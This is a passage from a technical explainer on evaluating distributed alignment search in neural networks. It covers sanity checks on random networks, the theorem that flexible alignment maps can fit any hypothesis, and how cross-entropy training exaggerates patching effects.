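In the random network, Wu and colleagues could push the output just as well towards "dog" and "give", words unrelated to the task. Arora and colleagues turned this into a systematic control for *CausalGym*. If the original task is to continue sentences with "John" using "he" and sentences with "Jane" using "she", the control keeps both groups of sentences but changes the correct continuations to "dog" and "give". They define a method's selectivity as its effect on the log odds in the original task minus its effect in the control task.

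The table compares DAS with a linear probe. In the "any" task, a sentence that begins "No athlete" continues with "any", and one that begins "The athlete" continues with "some".

| Pythia model and task | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31m, "author near the senators" | 3.62 | 2.87 | 3.28 | 4.80 |
| 31m, "any" | 5.16 | 0.66 | 2.04 | 1.88 |
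| 31m, average of 29 tasks | 5.82 | 2.75 | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| 1b, average of 29 tasks | 10.74 | 3.34 | 3.66 | 4.24 |

DAS has much larger average effects than the probe, but its advantage in selectivity is small in the 31m model and disappears in the 1b model. In one task, most of the DAS effect on "is" and "are" is specific to those words, but in the other, DAS can move "dog" and "give" almost as far as it moves "any" and "some". The probe's direction is the same in the control because it depends only on the two groups of sentences, which don't change. Patching along that direction can move the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way, so the probe's selectivity can exceed its effect.

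When selectivity is low, the size of the effect is not evidence that the direction found for "any" reflects a mechanism the model uses, because DAS can produce nearly the same effect on a control task for which the model has learned no mechanism. Low selectivity does not prove that the direction is spurious, though, because DAS trains a separate direction for the control task.

A two-number state shows how a single direction can do this. Suppose the first number is 1 for one group of sentences and −1 for the other, and no later layer reads it. The second number is always 0, but a later layer would output "dog" if it were positive and "give" if it were negative. Let the trained direction be (0.6, 0.8), the base state (−1, 0) and the source state (1, 0). The source lies 1.2 further along this direction than the base, so the patch adds 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 0.96), and the new state is (−0.28,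 0.96). The later layer then outputs "dog", or "give" if the base and source are exchanged.

The direction thus connects a number that differs between the groups but has no effect to a number that is 0 in both groups but would affect the later layer if it changed. Copying the whole state would leave the second number at 0 and change nothing. The difference between the groups and the later layer's response to the second number both existed before the rotation, which only connected them. More dimensions give an optimiser more such combinations to choose from, which may be why wide random networks are easier to align.

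Arora and colleagues also ran DAS on checkpoints from throughout Pythia-1b's training. On both tasks, one about "any" and one about questions with "who", DAS found a causal effect at every checkpoint, even in the newly initialised model. They conclude that DAS probably owes much of its advantage over other methods to having access to the model's outputs while DAS itself is being trained.

### Checks on BERT

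Geiger and colleagues ran their random-network check only on the small network for hierarchical equality. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* extends the check to their second experiment, on the language model BERT. The task, MoNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply "The people are not playing instruments". The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second.

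| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, three runs | 0.872, 0.892, 0.952 |
| Random BERT, intervention sizes of 64, 128 and 256 | 0.360, 0.385, 0.393 |
| Trained BERT, shuffled targets | 0.507 |
| Trained BERT, random binary variables | 0.503 |

The last two rows use the same network and DAS settings as the first, so the failure comes from the targets. The training loss also stayed high, at 680 for shuffled targets and 2,373 for random variables, compared with 77 for the original hypothesis, so DAS did not fit even the examples it was trained on. A rotation of BERT's 768-dimensional state has almost 295,000 free angles, but these were not enough to memorise arbitrary answers.

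The random network's scores need more caution. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* describes them as below the chance level of 0.50, which is odd because a network that always gives the same answer should be right about half the time. On balanced labels, that network's average F1 score (another measure of accuracy) would be 0.333, and the paper reports the same task score for BERT with random upper layers. The IIA figures may therefore be F1 scores too, in which case 0.393 is slightly better than a constant answer, though it is far below 0.952 on either measure.

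Another test replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top. When only the final classifier was randomised, IIA fell only from 0.952 to 0.947, although the unpatched network's F1 score on the task fell from 0.999 to 0.76. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* takes this as a sign that the causal structure lies in the representations rather than the classifier. Training may instead have fitted the rotation to the random classifier, which would be leakage on a small scale. Randomising the top encoder layer as well lowered IIA to 0.682, and randomising the top four lowered it to 0.517. DAS evidently could not make up for the loss of several trained layers.

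DAS can also fail on a variable that seems natural for the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained Boundless DAS to swap the carry between two arithmetic problems with four-digit numbers. On new problems, one version of the patched model gave the exact predicted answer only 1.6% of the time, and another 12.5%. Wu and colleagues caution that such a failure does not prove the variable is missing, since a network could represent it in a way that no rotation isolates.

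### Plausible wrong hypotheses

These results show that DAS cannot fit every target. They are much weaker evidence about whether it might favour a wrong hypothesis that resembles the right one. No rule connects shuffled targets with the inputs, so DAS could fit them only by memorising them. A plausible wrong hypothesis does supply a rule, and it may predict most of the same outputs as the correct one. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* acknowledges that it tested only obviously wrong causal models.

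A rotation alone can produce this kind of mistake in the small network for hierarchical equality. Suppose again that a layer only copies the four objects, coded as 0 or 1, and that the next layer computes *h*₁ to *h*₄ from them. Rotating (*w*, *x*) by 45 degrees gives two coordinates, the first proportional to *w* − *x* and the second to *w* + *x*. With (0, 0, 1, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 0) as the source, swapping only the first coordinate changes the base's (*w*, *x*) from (0, 0) to (−½, ½). Now *w* − *x* is −1, so the network outputs false, as the high-level model predicts.

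The same swap works for every pair of inputs, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend only on *w* − *x*. IIA is therefore 100% for the hypothesis that this layer stores *L*. But the layer stores the two objects, and the swapped coordinate has three possible values instead of two. The next layers still have to compute whether it is zero.

In BERT, Geiger and colleagues found that DAS scored 1.00 for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second, and 0.96 for a rival high-level model whose variable is only the identity of the substituted word. They then fixed the rotation learned for entailment and trained a second one inside its subspace, to test whether that subspace contained the word's identity. This scored up to 0.98, so they concluded that the apparent entailment variable was really a pair of word identities. In the hierarchical equality network, the same test for the first object's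 identity scored only 0.50 to 0.51, which supports the claim that the network represented the relation between the objects without keeping their identities.

The hypothesis that *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* treats as correct, which scored 0.952, contains this same entailment variable.

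## Can a flexible enough map match any network to any hypothesis?

DAS limits the alignment map to rotations and reflections, but the definition allows any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with that full freedom, and under five assumptions, every high-level causal model fits every network perfectly. A perfect IIA would then be no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

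### The theorem

In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer and for every possible output, some state makes the later layers produce that output.
4. The network has room for the high-level model. Each variable can have a neuron of its own, in the order in which the model computes the variables, and every layer has at least one neuron left over.
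5. The network solves the task.

The first three assumptions hold at least roughly for language models. Texts can be put in a list because each one is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different states, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. In the paper's test of a small network trained on hierarchical equality, no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same state in any of ten repetitions. The third assumption can fail because the last layer of a language model may be unable to make some tokens the most likely, but earlier research found that this rarely happens.

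The assumptions require only that the network solves the task, represents different inputs differently and is large enough, not that it computes the hypothesised variables.

### A lookup table for four inputs

A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a layer in a network for hierarchical equality has two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and the later layers use only this number. The second is a serial number that differs between inputs and has no effect on the output. For four inputs, the states are:

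| Input | Objects | *L* | *R* | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | equal | equal | (1, 1) |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 0 | unequal | unequal | (1, 2) |
| C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | unequal | equal | (−1, 3) |
| D | 1, 1, 0, 1 | equal | unequal | (−1, 4) |

The network has already computed the answer by this layer, so it no longer uses *L* or *R*. A researcher can still build a map that finds *L* here. The map gives each state a code with two coordinates, both equal to the state's serial number, so A gets (1, 1), B gets (2, 2), and so on. The researcher declares that the first coordinate holds *L* and the second holds everything else.

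With A as the base and B as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives the code (2, 1). No input produces this code by itself, so the researcher can translate it back into any unused state. The high-level model predicts false, because *L* is now unequal while *R* is still equal. The researcher therefore chooses (−1, 21), a state from which the later layers output false. The same procedure fills in the whole table:

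| Base | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) true | (−1, 21) false | (−1, 31) false | (1, 41) true |
| B | (−1, 12) false | (1, 2) true | (1, 32) true | (−1, 42) false |
| C | (1, 13) true | (−1, 23) false | (−1, 3) false | (1, 43) true |
| D | (−1, 14) false | (1, 24) true | (1, 34) true | (−1, 4) false |

Every output agrees with the high-level model, so IIA is 100%. The map is invertible because the sixteen codes correspond to sixteen different states, and one can extend it to all other pairs of numbers. To support another hypothesis, the researcher only has to change some of the signs. For example, if the variable is the identity of the first object, swapping it from B into A replaces 0 with 0. The answer should stay true, so (2, 1) becomes (1, 21).

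The construction needs each assumption. If A and C had the same state, the map could not give them different codes. If no state led to "false", the researcher would have no state to choose for half of the swaps. The leftover coordinate records the base input. An infinite list of inputs makes the table infinite too, but it uses only a tiny part of the available states, so the researcher never runs out.

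The fifth assumption matters only when base and source are the same input, so that the swap leaves the network's output unchanged. A network that got all four inputs wrong would still match the high-level model on the twelve swaps between different inputs. This helps explain how networks that cannot do a task can still score highly on interventions.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that an optimiser could find it. The table also doesn't determine what should happen with a fifth input. The earlier map for the copying network at least followed a rule by comparing *w* with *x*, whereas this one is just a list of answers.

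### Three kinds of map on small networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests what happens in practice by training three kinds of map, each reflecting a different view of how networks store information. The identity map leaves the state unchanged, so the units swapped are whole neurons. The orthogonal map, used in standard DAS, allows linear subspaces to be swapped instead. The third map, a reversible residual network (RevNet), allows for arbitrary non-linear encodings.

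A RevNet stays invertible by changing only one part of the state at a time. It splits the state into two halves, *a* and *b*, and replaces *a* with *a* + *F*(*b*), where *F* is a small neural network. Then it changes *b* in the same way, using the new *a*. If *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *F* squares its input, the first step changes *a* to 1 + 4 = 5. Since *b* is still 2 after that step, subtracting 4 recovers the original *a*. *F* need not be invertible, so it can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Adding or widening layers makes the map more flexible.

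On a trained network for hierarchical equality, the orthogonal map reproduced the pattern from the original DAS experiments, with much lower IIA for *L* and *R* at the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect at all three layers. Whether the network appears to stop keeping *L* and *R* apart by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. On a network with random weights, which had not learned the task, the most flexible RevNet still exceeded 80% IIA at the first layer.

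Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then combines the results with "or". The other checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair matches, then combines the results with "and".

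The researchers trained one network to store the two intermediate results of the "or" algorithm in its second layer. The orthogonal map gave near-perfect IIA for that algorithm and about 0.75 for the "and" algorithm. In a second network, trained to use the "and" algorithm, the orthogonal map gave near-perfect IIA for "and" and about 0.65 for "or". With a RevNet, the difference in IIA between the two algorithms almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared in the second.

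This is stronger evidence than the random networks provide, because researchers need a map that can choose between two plausible algorithms, and here a flexible map failed to do so. It supports orthogonal maps less strongly, because the training forced each variable into a fixed set of neurons, where an orthogonal map was bound to be able to find it. Ordinary training may not store variables so neatly.

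### The hypothesis that stayed near 50%

For the algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, IIA on hierarchical equality stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map, including the RevNet. The researchers traced this to the size of the RevNet, which would mean it isn't a counterexample to the theorem. The RevNet was apparently too small to memorise 1,280,000 training interventions, of which it fitted no more than 55%. When trained on only 1,000, it fitted more than 99% of them.

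The trained network also made this hypothesis particularly hard to fit. In its third layer, the closest states from inputs with the same values of *L* and *R* were only about 0.0003 apart, while the closest states from inputs that differed in *L* or *R* were about 0.015 apart. For the raw inputs, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. Training had pushed together inputs that are equivalent for the task, so a map must separate almost identical states to recover the first object.

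So the failure reflects something about the network only because the RevNet had limited capacity. A larger RevNet might have fitted this hypothesis too, leaving no difference between the hypotheses.

### Random language models

The study also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

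The researchers swapped half of the dimensions of the state at the middle layer. With a RevNet, they reached perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and after full training they aligned less well than randomly initialised models of the same size. This suggests that IIA measures how easily a map can tell the inputs apart rather than how well a model carries out the algorithm. The researchers suggest that the states of small models bunch together in a few directions late in training, which makes the differences between inputs harder for the RevNet to use.

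They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one at random initialization. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The orthogonal map came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

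These scores came from sentences held out of the map's training, so the RevNet had not simply memorised them. However, the training and test sentences used the same names. When the test sentences used different names, even a complex map could no longer align the random model. In the trained model, the RevNet still reached perfect IIA and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which the ordinary test set failed to do.

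The results varied somewhat across five further versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random seed. One never learned the task, and the researchers found no alignment in another that had learned it. They suspect that they had not tuned the RevNet's training well enough for that model.

### Complexity against accuracy

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow flexible maps, nearly any hypothesis may fit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the Pythia experiment, for example, simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. That looks like a sign of real learning, but no rule determines how simple a map must be before its success counts as evidence.

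Researchers had the same problem with probes several years earlier. If every input has its own state, a powerful enough probe can assign any label to any input, just as the map above assigned any output to any swap. But a weak probe may miss information that the network has. Without an agreed theory of how networks encode information, researchers could not say which probe was right.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reviews several remedies that researchers tried, none of which settled the debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for a probe's ability to memorise. Arora and colleagues later adapted this idea to interventions, using the arbitrary continuations "dog" and "give". Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Voita and Titov (2020) used description length, which penalises complex probes. Burns and colleagues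 dropped the labels in CCS.

A penalty on description length would be large for a lookup table. A table for 1,000 inputs has to specify the outcome of 999,000 swaps between different inputs, while an orthogonal map on a state of 16 numbers has only 120 free angles. But a penalty on complexity would not rule out every misleading map, because the map for the copying network needs only the short rule "compare *w* with *x*".

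### Putnam, Searle and the rock

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. One early answer was that the object's states must map to the computation's states so that changes in the object mirror changes in the computation. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a program passes through the states X, Y and X, and a rock warming in the sun passes through three physical states. If we map the rock's first and third states to X and its second to Y, the rock counts as running the program under this condition.

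Chalmers (1996) responded with a stricter condition. The state of the computation must have several components, each component must correspond to a part of the object, and the causal relations between those parts must match the program. The rock fails this test because the mapping covers only what happened to it, not what would have happened if it had started in a different state.

An interchange intervention is a test of that kind, since it changes one component and checks the consequence, but the lookup map still passes it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

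One could object that the coordinates of such a map are not real parts of the network. That objection requires an independent account of which parts are natural, or of what the network represents. Geiger and colleagues point out that an account of explanation based purely on interventions does not supply one. On such an account, the map is faultless, because it shows how to change the network to get every result that the high-level model predicts.

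### Prediction as a further requirement

Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that an unrestricted map shows that the network implements the algorithm, but only in a minimal sense that may explain very little.

They illustrate the point with another circuit for hierarchical equality. It computes *L* from the first two objects and, separately, computes the final answer from all four at once. The output copies this answer and does not depend on *L*. The circuit never computes *R* separately, but *L* and the answer determine it. *R* is "equal" if *L* is "equal" and the answer is true, or if *L* is "unequal" and the answer is false. The map from (*L*, answer) to (*L*, *R*) is therefore invertible. Changing *L* through this map while holding *R* fixed also changes the stored answer, so the output follows the high-level model perfectly.

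Most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the results of two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to what people expect from a good explanation. Researchers observe only a sample of a system's behaviour, and they usually want to predict what it will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell "up" from "down". A map that only lists the right outcomes for the known inputs gives no basis for such a prediction.

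They also note that the maps in the theorem proved very hard to learn, even with reversible networks (RevNets). That was true for the first-object hypothesis, but RevNets did learn perfect alignments for random language models. The failure on new names is better evidence for their position, because that map was easy enough to learn but still failed on names outside its training data.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether variables located by DAS can support predictions of this kind. They tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after the prompts changed. One of their five tasks was the price question that Wu and colleagues had put to Alpaca. They used DAS to locate the relevant variables on ordinary prompts in dollars, then changed the currency format.

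Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies the part of the model's state that represents the variable from a new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model has answered correctly. It then checks how often the patched model gives the output that the high-level model predicts. If the outputs usually match, the model has probably handled the new prompt the same way as the familiar ones, and its answer to the new prompt is likely to be correct.

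They measured success by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in its output and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last token of the prompt. It shows the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
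|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, added distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Across ten such changes, counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did not always do better on familiar prompts. On the price task in dollars, it scored 0.907 and the probe scored 0.955. The probe had evidently learned signs of a correct answer that were no longer reliable when the currency format changed.

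Huang and colleagues also compared the IIA of different alignments with how well they predicted correct answers. On familiar prompts, alignments with higher IIA generally predicted better, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some parts of the state in early layers had high IIA but predicted correct answers poorly on changed prompts, possibly because the model computes these early variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Two alignments with the same near-perfect IIA can therefore differ in how much they explain, and Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that predicts better.

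These results support the claim that some alignments capture more than the data used to find them. Every alignment in the study was linear, so the results do not show that flexible maps would do worse. The method also depends on a good high-level model. For multiple-choice questions, the high-level model described little more than the format, and on familiar prompts counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence.

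### What a linear map assumes

The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to rotations and reflections, but the test then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which networks can violate. Csordás and colleagues (2024) found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction stores a symbol and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position.

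In a simplified version with two symbols, let *a* have the direction (1, 0) and *b* the direction (0, 1). The first symbol in a sequence has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.1. The four possible sequences then have these states:

| Sequence | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 1) | (0, 1.1) |

All four states lie on one straight line, in the order of the table. The second symbol alternates along the line, so no linear boundary separates the sequences ending in *a* from those ending in *b*. An orthogonal map can't swap the second symbol either. With *ab* as the base and *ba* as the source, the correct result is *aa*, which lies on the opposite side of *ab* from the source. A linear swap can move the base towards the source along this line, but never away from it. DAS would therefore fail even though the network stores the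 second symbol, and Wu and colleagues warned about this kind of failure.

There are still good reasons to start with linear maps. The next layer of a network typically begins by multiplying the state by a matrix of weights, so it can easily read information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues suggest that linear maps may be more likely to pick out parts of the state that the system uses, and that such parts should generalize better to new inputs. The researchers who trained the RevNets lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because the orthogonal map matched Pythia's accuracy more closely, but they say they cannot formally justify this preference.

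The restriction to orthogonal maps also applies equally to rival variables, so when an orthogonal map fits *L* much better than it fits the first object's identity, the difference must come partly from the network. This comparison could still mislead if the network stores one variable linearly and the other nonlinearly.

Linearity does not rule out leakage either. A 45-degree rotation was enough to find *L* in a layer that only copied its inputs, and linear maps can produce excess effects. On the indirect-object task, the orthogonal map sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map itself had learned part of the task.

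Methods that depend on the linear representation hypothesis cannot easily test it. Geiger and colleagues list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. These studies all assume that a linear map can find the relevant variables if they are there. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But a search that uses only linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

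In a possible exception, *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) reports that an invertible non-linear map changed the behaviour of two language models far more effectively than a linear map trained in the same way. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and weak in the early ones, so the map could not succeed at just any layer. This pattern is consistent with a real non-linear feature, but also with a more flexible map that works best where the later layers are easiest to influence. The main experiments don't include a randomly initialised network, which could help distinguish these explanations.

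## Does changing the training objective take the hypothesis out?

Even a single linear direction can produce an effect that the network does not produce on its own, as the "dog" and "give" example showed. Cross-entropy contributes to this because it rewards larger effects. Researchers can keep the same class of maps and either train towards a different target or choose directions without running any intervention. Either change can shrink the effects, but researchers may still have to supply the hypothesis in another form.

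### Why a part can exceed the whole

Copying one direction of a state often changes the output more than copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes that direction. For example, Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that a DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

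Let Δ = *h_s* − *h_b* be the difference between the source and base states. Let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in the log odds of the source's answer for a small movement along each coordinate. To first order, meaning that the later layers respond roughly linearly, moving the state by *v* changes the log odds by *w*·*v*. Copying the whole state therefore has an effect of *w*·Δ. Copying along a direction *d* of length one moves the state by (*d*·Δ)*d*, which gives

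effect of *d* = (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

If several perpendicular directions span the whole space, the movements along them add up to Δ, so their effects add up to *w*·Δ. The effect of one direction can exceed this total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number, meaning that the rest of the state moves the output the opposite way.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1):

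| What is copied | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to it, (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate, so copying the whole state does not change it. Copying only the component along the best direction changes it by 0.354, and copying the perpendicular component as well cancels that change. The inputs differ only along (1, 0), and the best direction is 22.5 degrees away from that, so its larger effect does not mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

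If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, the output depends only on the coordinate that the inputs share, so copying the whole state has no effect. Copying only the component along (0.707, 0.707) still moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and has an effect of 0.5.

For a single pair of inputs, the best direction lies halfway between Δ and *w*. If the angle between them is θ, this direction's effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole, or 1.207 times at 45 degrees and about 3.4 times at 80 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output on tasks with only two possible answers, so a direction's effect there could far exceed that of the whole.

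A single direction cannot always exceed the whole state for many pairs at once. On indirect object identification with twenty names, none of the single directions found did so on average, because the pairs contrast so many different answers. DAS did exceed the whole state when it used 16-dimensional subspaces.

### Four objectives at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the explanation on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task and model, they trained a single direction with four objectives, using the same three random starting points for each:

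- cross-entropy on the source's answer
- the mean effect itself, where larger is better
- the squared error between the patch's effect on each pair and the total effect *T*, the change in log odds from replacing the whole input
- the objective of CDAS, a method that Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed to make interventions more faithful.

CDAS uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the patched output with the model's own next-word probabilities on the source input. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.7 on the source input. Cross-entropy loss would still fall if a patch raised this to 0.99, whereas the divergence is lowest when the patch reproduces the 0.7 and the probabilities of all the other words.

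They began with the final layer's state at the last position. Everything that affects the next word passes through this state, so copying all of it has an effect of exactly *T*. The medians for each model show where three of the objectives ended up:

| Objective | Effect of the trained direction |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 *T* |
| Squared error aimed at *T* | typically within 3% of *T* |
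| CDAS divergence | 0.91–1.06 *T* |

Of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, 1,124 had some direction with an effect clearly above *T*. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded *T* in 1,096 of these. In 27 of the remaining 28, the base answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability of less than 1%. Cross-entropy falls only a little when an improbable word becomes even less probable, so training on it missed part of the effect that maximizing the log odds alone would have found.

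The network, training pairs and starting points were the same for every objective, so the differences in the table come from the objective. Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either. On held-out prompts from *RAVEL*, cross-entropy DAS exceeded *T* in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could do so. Held-out data removes the effect of fitting a direction to particular cities or names, but not an exaggeration that applies to all of them.

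The exaggerated version can score higher on IIA. At the last state, the models' median IIAs were 0.96–1.00 with cross-entropy, 0.93–0.97 when the whole state was copied and 0.86–0.94 with squared error, so a benchmark that ranks methods by IIA would put the cross-entropy direction first.

### Inside the network

At earlier layers, a single position usually carries only part of the input's effect, so *T* is no longer the right comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured *G*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. They measured it in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, on 78 tasks, in every region of the sentence and at every second layer.

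One of their examples pairs the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a version that replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state has an effect of 0.09 *T*, while copying only the DAS direction has an effect of 0.86 *T*. A reader who saw only the DAS result would conclude that this site carries most of the sentiment.

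Across all models, cross-entropy DAS significantly exceeded *G* at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 *T*. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a positive effect even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 *T*.

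Much of the excess depends on changes in attention, the mechanism by which one position takes in information from others. A trained direction can make the last position attend more strongly to a site, even where copying the whole state would leave the attention almost unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values, 58% of the total excess over *G* disappeared, while the whole-state patches kept 90% of their total effect.

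A fixed target did not solve the problem by itself. With the squared error aimed at *T*, the effect still exceeded *G* by a median of 0.09 *T*, compared with 0.11 *T* for cross-entropy. That target rewards making one word produce the effect of the entire input, and training finds a direction that comes closer to doing so. With the same loss aimed at each site's own *G*, the effect followed *G* closely. At a site where *G* is 0.2 *T*, the fitted relationship gives an effect of about 0.18 *T*.

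Training toward *G* removes most of the exaggeration, but agreement with *G* can then no longer serve as an independent check, because the training optimizes for it. The researcher also still chooses the input pairs and the two answers whose log odds define *G*, and so decides which effect to look for, even though the network now determines how large that effect should be.

*T* and *G* are suitable targets when the patched network should give the source's answer, as in all of these tasks, but the hypotheses that DAS was designed to test can predict a different answer. In the earlier hierarchical equality example, the answer is "true" for both the base and the source, but swapping only *L* should give "false". The effect of the whole state therefore cannot supply a target for *L*, and the researcher still needs the high-level causal model.

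### CausalGym's ranking

Arora and colleagues also published scores for copying the whole state, although their main comparison leaves them out. Adding these scores to the comparison changes what DAS's lead appears to mean:

| Pythia model and task | Model's accuracy | Whole state | DAS | Probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14m, "ever" or "never" | 38% | 0.10 | 5.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
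| 31m, "any" or "some" | 84% | 2.09 | 5.16 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| 31m, average of 29 tasks | 74% | 2.44 | 5.82 | 2.22 | 1.80 |

In the first row, the model should continue "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" with "ever", or with "never" if the sentence begins with "The" instead of "No". The model does worse than guessing, and copying its whole state has almost no effect on which word it chooses. Yet the effect measured with DAS is larger than on the "any" task, which the bigger model can do.

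Tanyel and Ayvaz compared all the published scores in this way. At every model size, the median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times the whole-state score. DAS scored higher than the whole state in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods, including the random baseline, did so in only 112 of 1,740 entries.

They also found that the benchmark's code had swapped the token positions for the base and source inputs, an error that affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected it and reran those tasks on the five smallest models. The difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and probes reached 0.96–1.00. The published ranking therefore understated both methods on these tasks. PCA stayed at 0.12–0.36, so the error does not explain its poor scores. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score.

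Correcting for arbitrary labels gives a similar result. In every model larger than Pythia-31m, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task.

The difference also matters for maps of where a model processes information. Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace how Pythia-1b decides between "any" and "some". In their account, information about the negation passes from the start of the sentence to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map, whole-state patching supported this path. But DAS also showed effects of 1.1–1.4 *T* at the opening "No" or "The" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06 *T* because the network had already moved the information elsewhere.

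The corrected comparison also weakens the published sentiment result. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated that experiment, the direction scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85% to 137%. That range includes 100%, so the direction may not exceed the whole state.

### Are objectives that ignore the output safer?

A difference of means is computed without running the later layers, so the method doesn't select for a large effect. Inside the network, its effects stayed near *G*, at 88% of the whole-state total. The average gradient gave 93%, but the direction halfway between the two gave 211%, even though it was not trained. An exaggerated effect therefore doesn't require training, only a direction that combines what differs between the inputs with what influences the output. Training on cross-entropy finds such directions because they lower the loss.

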